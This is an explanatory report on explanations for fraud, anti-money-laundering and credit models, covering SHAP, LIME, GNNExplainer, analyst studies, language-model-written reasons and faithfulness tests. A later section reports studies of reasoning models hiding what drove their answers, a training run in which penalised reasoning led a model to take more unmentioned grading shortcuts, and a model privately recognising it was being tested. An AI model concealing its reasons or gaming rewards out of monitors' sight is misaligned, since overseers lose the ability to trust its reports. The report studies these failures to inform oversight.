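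Most features in a credit model describe the applicant, but many in a laundering model describe accounts connected to the customer. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, added features such as the number of distinct senders to a boosted tree model. In a controlled test with fraud rings spread over several accounts, the model with these features found every fraudulent transaction, while the model without them missed about a quarter. The features did not improve results on the full test set. SHAP can measure how much such a feature contributed to an alert's score, but "nine first-time payers, +9" does not tell the analyst which of the nine to investigate.

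The analyst also needs facts that the model may not have. Mother's Day explained the florist's cash, but an attribution can include only the model's inputs. The analyst has to establish who paid whom and why, then judge whether an innocent explanation is believable. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared lists of features with explanations that traced a path between accounts. They rated the paths higher on every measure and said that the lists left them to infer people's intentions from fragments. The study measured their opinions and did not test whether the paths led to better decisions.

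### How explanations of graph models choose what to show

Some banks' models learn directly from the network of payments. A graph neural network treats accounts as nodes and payments as links. In each layer, the model combines each account's data with data from the accounts it is linked to, so a three-layer model can use information from accounts up to three payments away.

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a widely used method for explaining such models. It selects a subgraph, a small part of the network, in four steps:

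1. It takes all the links that the model could have used for this output.
2. It gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and runs the model on the weighted network.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the model keeps its original output with as little total weight as possible.
4. It removes the links with low weights and shows the rest.

In simplified form, the software minimises

$$-\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk}),$$

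where $y$ is the model's original output, $A$ is the table of links, $X$ holds the features and $\sigma(M)$ is the table of weights. The first term penalises losing the output, and the second penalises a large subgraph. Checking every possible subgraph would take far too long, so the software settles for a good one that may not be the best.

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this procedure looks for links that are enough to produce the output. The procedure can therefore leave out other links that matter just as much. Suppose the florist receives money from two shell companies, and either link alone would keep the score at 91. Because the procedure penalises larger explanations, it tends to show only one. If the analyst finds a genuine invoice for that link, they may close the alert without seeing the other.

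A counterfactual method looks instead for links whose removal would change the output, so it would have to show both companies. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (2025) gives a Bitcoin example where the two kinds of method select different subgraphs for the same illicit address.

An explanation can't include links beyond the model's reach. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested GNNExplainer on synthetic data with planted laundering rings. For five transactions from each of seven laundering patterns, they compared the payments GNNExplainer ranked highest with the rest of the ring. The overlap (payments in both sets divided by payments in either) averaged 21.4% for their best model, compared with 1.0% for random selection and 10.5% for the weights that the model itself gives to neighbouring accounts.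 Only about three in ten of the payments that GNNExplainer highlighted belonged to the ring.

Overlap depended heavily on the pattern. It was 35% where many accounts paid into one, but 4% for "stacked" patterns, because on average only 24% of the ring was within the model's reach. Shahbazi and colleagues left an eighth pattern out of the average because none of the ring was within reach. Overlap compares the explanation with the ring, not with the model, so it does not measure faithfulness, although they treat it as if it did. If the model had relied mainly on the payment format, an explanation that recovered the whole ring would be plausible but unfaithful.

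Some graph models also discard the direction of payments, so their explanations cannot distinguish the source of the money from its destination. On synthetic networks where direction mattered, keeping this information raised GNNExplainer's score for ranking the correct links from 0.793 to 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (Sun, Li and Dong, 2025, *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*). Even a correct subgraph may need more context. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) warns that people can read a static diagram in conflicting ways and suggests showing SHAP values alongside it.

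### Two experiments with the same three analysts

The most careful tests of explanations with working analysts concern payment fraud. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed transactions at an online retailer. They received only the transactions that the retailer's model, a type of random forest, could not classify with confidence. The researchers selected 1,300 of these so that half were fraudulent.

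The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an older method for tree models). Each listed in plain language the six features with the largest contributions to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision | Agreement (kappa) |
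|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. Accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and analysts using any of the three explanation methods were still less accurate than with the data alone. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score reduced accuracy because all the transactions were close to the model's cutoff, where its predictions are least certain.

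The figures for agreement are weak evidence, because only about one transaction in eight was reviewed by all three analysts. LIME also used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. Analysts may have agreed so often when using LIME because they saw nearly the same reasons every time, not because they made better decisions.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer but made it more realistic. It kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 transactions per condition, and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. It also added two placebo conditions, in which the "explanation" listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet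 address.

Their main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value, and a blocked legitimate order as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
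| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score improved speed and accuracy, though the revenue lost barely changed. Most of the time saved probably came from fewer escalations, since the researchers added ten minutes for each one. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every order would have scored 85%, higher than any condition in the table.

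The explanations slowed the analysts down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did not significantly improve any measure. The analysts rated the placebos much lower than the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good with either. They also felt more confident with real explanations. With LIME, they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

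The study doesn't rule out that explanations do harm. The share of fraud caught was about ten percentage points lower with real explanations than with the score alone, but each condition included only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the difference amounts to roughly eight cases. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, because analysts saw SHAP explanations before any others and placebos last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

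In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations helped them see where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions. They also suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction.

### Newer evidence

Recent studies report larger benefits, but most compare a complete new system with an old one. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a month of live use in which three full-time analysts worked with a system that finds money-mule accounts and explains them in text written by a language model. Its alerts had a yield of over 89%, compared with 61% for the older rules. The analysts said the text reduced their mental effort and drew attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor. But the higher yield could come entirely from the new detection model. If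 yield depends on the analysts' own verdicts, persuasive text could also raise it without helping them find more criminals.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) is a better-controlled study of a different task. Fourteen analysts at two Chinese securities regulators looked for companies that overstated their use of AI. Analysts who received reports setting out the evidence for each claim found a share of true cases 28.3 percentage points higher than colleagues with standard tools. They also worked 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. The comparison group saw no AI verdict, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from the verdict. Still, a report that links each claim to evidence gives analysts something to check, unlike a list of six features.

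Analysts may check an AI's suggestions even without being asked to. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied a police-type task, deciding whether crimes have the same offender, and found that analysts often compared the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods. It recommends building those methods into the same tool.

### Over-reliance on plausible reasons

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. In alert review, a convincing reason can lead an analyst to escalate an innocent customer's account. An analyst may also close a true alert if the stated reason has an innocent explanation but the model's score came mainly from something else. The florist's cash deposits could have misled an analyst in this way.

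A good written explanation is no evidence that the verdict is right. Sharma gave uncertain cases to an AI agent that could see the model's score, its SHAP values and similar past cases. The agent was right 65.0% of the time, while applying a simple cutoff to the model's score was right 71.7% of the time. When the agent disagreed with the model, it usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale for each of these mistakes.

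In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral written explanation, but their accuracy did not improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit, with explanations raising the share of cases in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between good and bad advice.

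Following an AI more often improves results if the AI is usually right. But many laundering alerts are false, as in the earlier test on mule accounts, so following the AI more often could make an analyst's decisions worse.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer, in an experiment with 199 people. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, the designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. A bank that chose its screen design by asking analysts what they liked would probably reject the most effective ones.

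These designs also take time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* assumes 20 minutes per alert. In its scenario with 12 to 14 analysts, five extra minutes per alert would require three or four more analysts. US banks aren't supposed to make up the time by generating fewer alerts, because the FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not set the number of alerts just to suit existing staff.

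*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing a supporting explanation only when the user's trust in the AI is low, on the grounds that sceptical users will examine it critically while trusting users would just accept it. A bank would need to measure trust from one alert to the next. A simpler option is to hide the explanation on a random sample of alerts and compare analysts' decisions with and without it, as the fraud experiments did.

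### Judging decisions when the truth is unknown

Fraud researchers can mark each decision right or wrong because cardholders dispute payments they did not make. Money laundering rarely produces such complaints. If a bank tested explanations by hiding them on some alerts, it would therefore learn whether analysts' decisions changed, but not whether they improved. Agreement between analysts would not show that their decisions were right, since the same misleading explanation can persuade all of them.

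The fraud results may not carry over to laundering. The retailer's analysts spent about a minute on each transaction, and reading an explanation took up much of that. In a 20-minute laundering review, the reading time hardly matters, and an explanation that pointed to the right transfer early could save much more time. A misleading explanation could also do more damage, because the analyst might pursue the wrong lead for the whole review.

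Synthetic data comes with the fraud labels that real data often lacks, but the simulation can make fraud too easy to detect. Sharma found that in PaySim, a popular set of simulated mobile payments, the change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount for 99.45% of fraudulent transactions and only 21.3% of legitimate ones. A model that used this pattern achieved almost perfect results. A faithful explanation would have named the sender's balance. That sounds sensible, so an analyst might have accepted it without realising that the pattern came from the simulator.

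A bank could judge analysts' decisions more accurately by having experienced investigators fully examine a random sample of alerts, including closed ones, without seeing the model's explanations. It could then check how often the original analysts reached the same conclusion, and whether they did so less often when the explanation was misleading. The investigators would still miss any laundering that leaves no trace in the bank's own records.

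## Reasons written by language models

Pratama and Tseng, who compared SHAP with LIME on loan data, cite research in which readers preferred a language model's written explanation to a raw table of attributions. According to Evite and colleagues, financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values, rules or policies into text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. Some of these systems also retrieve passages from the bank's own documents. Retrieval can help the system quote the lending policy accurately, but it doesn't show that the credit model followed the policy.

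A bank can also ask a language model to guess another model's reasons, or have the language model make the decision and explain it. Both uses can produce false reasons, but at different points.

| What the language model does | What it works from | How a false reason can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Puts computed attributions into prose | The attribution table | The table may be wrong, or the text may omit, reverse or add to what is in it |
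| Guesses why another model gave its output | The customer's data and the score | The language model can't see how the other model works, so it relies on general knowledge |
| Makes the decision and explains it | The customer's file | The explanation may leave out something that influenced the decision |

### Turning attributions into prose

Pratama and Tseng built a system that writes explanations for loan decisions:

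1. Four boosted tree ensembles and a neural network each estimate the risk of default, and a second, smaller network combines their estimates.
2. SHAP and LIME each attribute the combined estimate to the applicant's features.
3. The software rescales the two sets of attributions and averages them.
4. It sends a language model the four features with the largest averages and the direction of each. It adds the estimated risk, the applicant's data and lists of the features that matter most across all applicants.
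5. The language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, writes a short explanation. It always picks the likeliest next word, so the same input produces the same text.

One explanation audited in detail concerned a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who had asked to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The system estimated the risk of default at 94%.

| Factor | Effect on risk according to the attributions | Effect on risk according to the text |
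|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture as the loan's purpose | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it | Raised it |

The language model reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named: the venture (attribution 0.07), income (0.06) and age (0.01). It also left out the loan amount, which had an attribution of 0.33, about three times the next largest.

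The text is fluent and would probably satisfy a hurried loan officer. But an applicant who read it might try to raise their income, although asking for a smaller loan would probably help more. If the lender used the text in an adverse action notice, the notice would omit a principal reason, which the commentary to Regulation B forbids.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model followed its general knowledge of credit over the attributions, because it had learned that young borrowers and speculative ventures are risky. That does not explain the error about income, since it is also general knowledge that a high income lowers the risk. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described the applicant as high-risk, so the language model presented every factor it picked as a reason for the high risk.

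The audit concludes that a carefully restricted prompt is not enough to keep explanations accurate. However, the prompt in its appendix is not very restrictive. It doesn't tell the language model to mention only the four supplied features or to preserve the direction of each feature's effect. It also asks for a comparison with typical cases and a recommendation, neither of which the attributions can support. Phi-2 is also very small by current standards, and a single case can't show how often such errors occur. The audit does show that a language model given the correct direction may not reproduce it in the text.

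General knowledge does not reliably indicate whether a feature raised or lowered an applicant's estimated risk. Across 100 applicants, income raised the estimated risk for about half and lowered it for the others. Pratama and Tseng regard this as a sign that the attributions are unstable, but it could be normal. Even if more income always reduced the risk, income would get a positive attribution for applicants who earned less than the reference case and a negative one for those who earned more. The language model therefore has to take the direction from each applicant's own table.

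A language model can describe the table accurately and still repeat its faults. In this system, owning a home outright ranked first overall under LIME but eleventh under SHAP, and averaging such different rankings produces one that neither method supports. The language model also received only the top four features, which on average carried 72% of an applicant's total SHAP attribution.

Past defaults ranked 16th out of 17 features, probably because the lender's loan grade already reflected them. An explanation could correctly list the grade as a reason without showing the applicant that an old default had contributed to it.

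### Copying a ranking

Larger language models can copy a list of features almost perfectly. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They took 500 loans for each of these two models, with equal numbers of correctly predicted defaults, correctly predicted repayments, missed defaults and false alarms. They gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each loan's features in order of importance and told them to return the same list.

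Only one of the 3,000 lists contained an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". The slip is small, but on a notice it would be a false statement that a reader would have no reason to doubt.

The test was much easier than writing an explanation, because the language models received no attributions or directions and wrote no prose. It could not have detected the kind of reversal that Pratama and Tseng found. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a language model would still follow the supplied ranking if it were shuffled to conflict with the borrower's data. That would have been a better test of whether general knowledge can override the attributions.

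### Checking each sentence against the attributions

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on a finished explanation. Let $D$ be the set of features supplied to the language model and $a_j$ the attribution of feature $j$. Each claim in the explanation consists of a feature $j$ and a claimed direction $s$, which is +1 for raising the risk and −1 for lowering it.

| Check | Requirement | In words |
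|---|---|---|
| Membership | $j \in D$ | The text names only features from the supplied list |
| Direction | $s = \text{sign}(a_j)$ | Each feature has the same direction in the text as in the table |
| Coverage | the $j$ with the largest $\lvert a_j \rvert$ appears in the text | The text includes the most important feature |

The audited explanation fails all three checks. It cites age, which was not among the four supplied features, gets three directions wrong, and omits the loan amount. Pratama and Tseng recommend that a lender discard any text that fails and use a fixed template instead.

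Once the software has a list of claims, the checks are automatic and almost free, as they say, but extracting that list from ordinary prose is harder. "Home ownership status" could refer to any of several columns in the data, and the word "despite" can reverse a factor's stated effect. A second language model could extract the claims, but it could also misread them.

The checks can also miss an invented cause. For the applicant whose high debts got 35 points and whose missed payment got 25, a language model might write, "After losing income, you built up high debts, which caused you to miss a payment." Both real factors appear in the right order and count against the applicant. But the credit model had no information about a loss of income, and the attributions do not show that the debts caused the missed payment.

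The membership check would catch the lost income only if the software recognised it as a factor. The causal link would pass all three checks because it connects two features allowed in the text. The audited explanation has the same problem when it presents the venture as unique to the case, because the attributions do not compare this applicant with others. A lender therefore needs a stricter rule that rejects any claim with no matching entry in the table, including causal claims, comparisons with other customers and advice.

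One way to apply such a rule is to have the language model fill in a form with a feature name and a direction for each reason. Software then checks the entries against the attributions and builds the sentences from approved phrases. Geng and colleagues' copying test suggests that current language models could fill in the names reliably. But with only four standard reasons to give, the software could fill in the form itself, so using a language model for an adverse action notice adds risk and little benefit. A language model is more useful to an analyst, who needs the attributions combined with transactions and customer records, but the resulting text contains many more claims to check.

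Checking a sample of explanations is not enough when the bank produces them in large numbers. If a bank audits 300 explanations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bank that sends 10,000 a month could be sending 100 false ones. It is safer to check every explanation automatically and have people audit a sample to find what the automatic checks miss.

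### Guessing the reasons for another model's score

Geng and colleagues also tested the language models without giving them the ranking. They gave the models each borrower's data and estimated risk, and asked for the four features that had contributed most to the estimate. One version of the prompt included two worked examples, the training loans with the highest and lowest estimated risk. The table shows the average share of the four features that matched the reference ranking. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average match of 16.7%.

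| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without examples, none of the language models got all four features right for any loan. With examples, the best result for XGBoost was three loans out of 500. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than chance on the logistic regression, so what they had learned about what matters in lending made their answers about this model less accurate.

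The reference ranking may be partly to blame. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value for that feature. Unless they rescaled the features first, this compares the borrower with someone whose values are all zero, including credit score. A language model would probably not make this comparison without examples, but two might be enough to reveal the pattern.

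The reference for XGBoost was SHAP, which is also an imperfect standard. In the Stanford study, the best tools agreed on fewer than half of the top four features for complex models. But those models had 652 features, so two tools would almost never agree by chance. Chance agreement is more likely with 24 features, which makes 38% a much weaker result.

Newer language models would probably score higher, but no language model can reliably explain a credit model from one applicant's data and predicted risk. Suppose one lender's model refuses applicants because of their email provider, and another's because they are under 25. Both models predict the same risk for a 22-year-old who uses that provider. A language model given only the application and the predicted risk has the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for identifying which reason applies.

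A language model working as an agent could run the credit model itself to see how it responds to different inputs. It could change the applicant's email provider, see how the score changes, then do the same with age. Its explanation would then be based on evidence about the credit model, much like explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP, and the bank could keep a record of the tests. The agent could still choose uninformative tests or misreport the results, so someone would need to check its explanation against that record.

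### When the language model makes the decision

A bank might give a language model the whole application and ask it to approve or refuse the loan. SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, but Regulation B still requires the stated reasons for a refusal to be accurate. The bank has no separate attribution table to compare those reasons with unless it computes one.

If the language model decides first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the decision. It is only text that plausibly follows a refusal of this application. Most refusals in the model's training data probably cite debts or missed payments, so the model is likely to cite them too if they appear in the applicant's file.

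Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, in what specialists call a chain of thought. This text can affect the decision, because the model reads it back as it goes along. But the answer need not depend on the written reasoning alone. If $x$ is the application, $r$ the written reasoning and $y$ the decision, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r).$$

The last term contains $x$ as well as $r$ because the model can still read the application when it decides. The email provider can therefore affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. It can also act through the first term by changing which facts the model writes about. The model might emphasize the applicant's steady job if they use one provider and their missed payment if they use another. Every sentence could be true, but the reasoning would still omit the email provider, which determined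 the emphasis.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models with rewards for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

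More capable models do not necessarily put more of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A loan decision is easy compared with the problems these models can solve, so a capable model may not need to write down much of its reasoning.

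### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can make the problem worse by penalising what a model writes. Google described an accidental case in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which accompanied *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run not used for any production model, a penalty for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

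According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related wording fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

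If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the reasoning by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

Suppose a lender trains a language model to assess applications and penalises any reasoning that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, because neighbourhood can be a proxy for ethnicity. The model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the neighbourhood or by using it without mentioning it. If the neighbourhood helps to predict repayment and training also rewards accurate predictions, the model has an incentive to use it without mentioning it. A validator would then find nothing wrong in the written reasons. It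 would be safer to test whether decisions change when only the neighbourhood changes, penalise the model if they do, and leave the reasoning unpenalised so that it can still serve as evidence.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the language model for reasons missing from its written explanation. As the model processes text, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. People cannot understand these numbers directly, so researchers build tools to translate them.

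Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together. One copy, $V$, turns a list of activations $h$ into a written description. The other, $R$, has to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In simplified form, training minimises the reconstruction error,

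$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

so a description earns a better score if it preserves more of the information in the activations.

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. The researchers confirmed the audit's findings with other methods. The descriptions also revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that a model had inferred from context.

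That ability could be useful in lending. An application may not state the applicant's sex, but a language model could infer it from a first name or a previous employer. If a description of the activations included "probably a woman", a validator would learn that the information was available inside the model, even if the written reasoning never mentioned it. The description would not show whether the information affected the decision. To find out, the validator would have to change the name or employer and run the application again.

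The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. It may not penalize a false detail if the second copy can still rebuild the activations. The tool is another language model writing plausible text about a system that the reader cannot inspect, so a bank would have to test its descriptions as it would any other explanation.

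Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians, which are tables of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, over many positions in text. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor results and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was more reliable than earlier versions at finding the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

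Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says its interpretability team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain everything that happens inside a model, and now focuses on work that can improve safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Smith described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete account of why a language model refused a loan is therefore unlikely to be available to banks soon.

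Many banks could not use these tools yet even if they were reliable, because the tools need access to the model's activations, its internal numbers. A bank that sends applications to a supplier's language model usually gets back only text. It would have to rely on the supplier's own monitoring or run an open model on its own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions of their tool for several popular open models. A bank's validators could test the tool on one of these models, using applications in which they had planted the decisive fact themselves.

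## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

A validator normally has no list of the model's true reasons, but can experiment on the model. If an explanation gives a missed payment as the main reason for a refusal, changing the payment record should change the score. The tests below all build on this idea, and an explanation can pass some and fail others. They apply mainly to feature attributions. For surrogates, the validator needs to check fidelity to the model, and for written reasons, each claim.

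### Remove the top-ranked features

To run a removal test on a refused applicant, a validator:

1. picks the few features with the largest attributions;
2. replaces their values with those of the reference case;
3. runs the model again and records how far the score falls;
4. repeats this with the same number of features picked at random.

Specialists call this fall in the score "comprehensiveness". If the explanation is faithful, removing the top-ranked features should lower the score much more than removing the random ones. For the applicant with a 70% risk, removing the high debts lowers the risk by 50 points and removing the missed payment lowers it by 40, so the test supports an attribution that ranks the debts first.

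The test can fail when one feature can substitute for another. In the earlier example with debt ratios from two credit bureaus, one high ratio is enough for the model to count debts as high. Removing one ratio leaves the risk at 70%, so a validator might conclude that debts played no part in the refusal. Removing both lowers the risk to 20%.

Step 4 matters more than it may seem. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran removal tests on food security data from Madagascar with 83 features. Their XGBoost model's output changed by about 38% on average whether they removed the top three features or the top 82. They attribute this to an overconfident model that reacts in the same way whatever they remove. But the result would look the same if the model relied only on the top three features, which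 would mean the explanation had identified the right ones. Removing three random features would have shown which account was right.

Their fidelity score is also reversed. It is 1 minus the relative change in the output when the "important" features are removed, so it is close to 1 when removing them changes almost nothing. They treat high values as good and average the score with a measure of stability to get a "Trust Score". Before adopting any measure, a validator should work out how a perfect explanation and a useless one would score on it.

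### Keep only the top-ranked features

The opposite test keeps the top-ranked features, replaces all the others with reference values, and records how much of the original score remains, a measure called sufficiency. With only the high debts, the applicant's risk is 30%, and with only the missed payment it is 20%. Neither is close to 70%, so the refusal depended on the combination. The test also works with the duplicate debt ratios, because keeping either one has the same effect as keeping both.

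*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) reports both tests on a public set of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. It uses AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random fraudulent transaction above a random legitimate one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the paper's XGBoost model scored 0.870 with all its features.

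| Features with the highest SHAP values | AUC lost by removing them | AUC with only these features |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Top 10 | 0.260 | 0.501 |
| Top 15 | 0.288 | 0.511 |

Removing five of the 431 features roughly halved the model's advantage over guessing, so SHAP had found features that mattered. With only those five features, however, the model's AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. Uddin and Aziz describe the explanations as highly faithful, but only the removal results support that. Replacing the other 426 features may have made the model give every transaction the same score, which would explain the AUC of 0.5.

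Their results for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, are harder to believe. Removing its top five features cut the AUC by 0.553, which would leave it far below chance. Removing the top ten, which include those five, cut it by only 0.067. When only the top ten were kept, the reported figure was −0.0014, but an AUC cannot be negative. A validator who got these numbers should check the test for mistakes before concluding that the explanation is unfaithful.

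### When the altered applicants cannot exist

Both tests can create impossible applicant files, as SHAP does when it fills in values independently. For example, if the explanation names an applicant's debt ratio of 45% as the main reason, and the software changes it to 20% without changing their income or their $18,000 of debts, the ratio no longer matches the other figures.

The score may barely move because other trees still respond to the $18,000. The validator may then reject a correct explanation. The score may instead drop sharply because the odd combination leads to endpoints that the training data hardly covered, which could make an unimportant feature look decisive. A SHAP explanation can have the same error as the test, so the two appear to confirm each other.

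A validator can create fewer impossible inputs by changing related features together and copying the whole group from one real applicant. Reporting how many altered files resemble any real one also helps. The validator can instead delete the features from the training data and retrain the model. This avoids impossible inputs, but it tests a new model, which may use a correlated feature instead and predict just as well. Retraining therefore shows whether the data contain a substitute for the deleted features, but not whether the original model relied on them.

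### Repeat the calculation

For methods that use random samples, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, a validator can keep the model and applicant fixed, rerun the explanation with 30 different seeds and compare the rankings. A second round should draw new background records for each run. Larger background sets usually give more stable results. Exact TreeSHAP with fixed background records will always pass the first round, so passing is not evidence that its reasons are right.

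Kendall's W summarises how well the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

$$W = \frac{12\,\sum_{j}(R_j - \bar R)^2}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs, $n$ is the number of features, $R_j$ is the sum of feature $j$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. Suppose two runs rank an applicant's debts first, a missed payment second and time in the job third, while a third run swaps the top two. $W$ is then 0.78, even though the main reason changed in one run out of three. A validator should therefore also report how often the reasons on the notice stay the same.

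Uddin and Aziz consider values above 0.7 suitable for regulatory documentation, but US guidance sets no such threshold. They measured $W$ across 30 random samples of 200 transactions each:

| Model | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.991 |
| Transformer | 0.509 |
| LSTM | 0.496 |
| Graph neural network | 1.000 |

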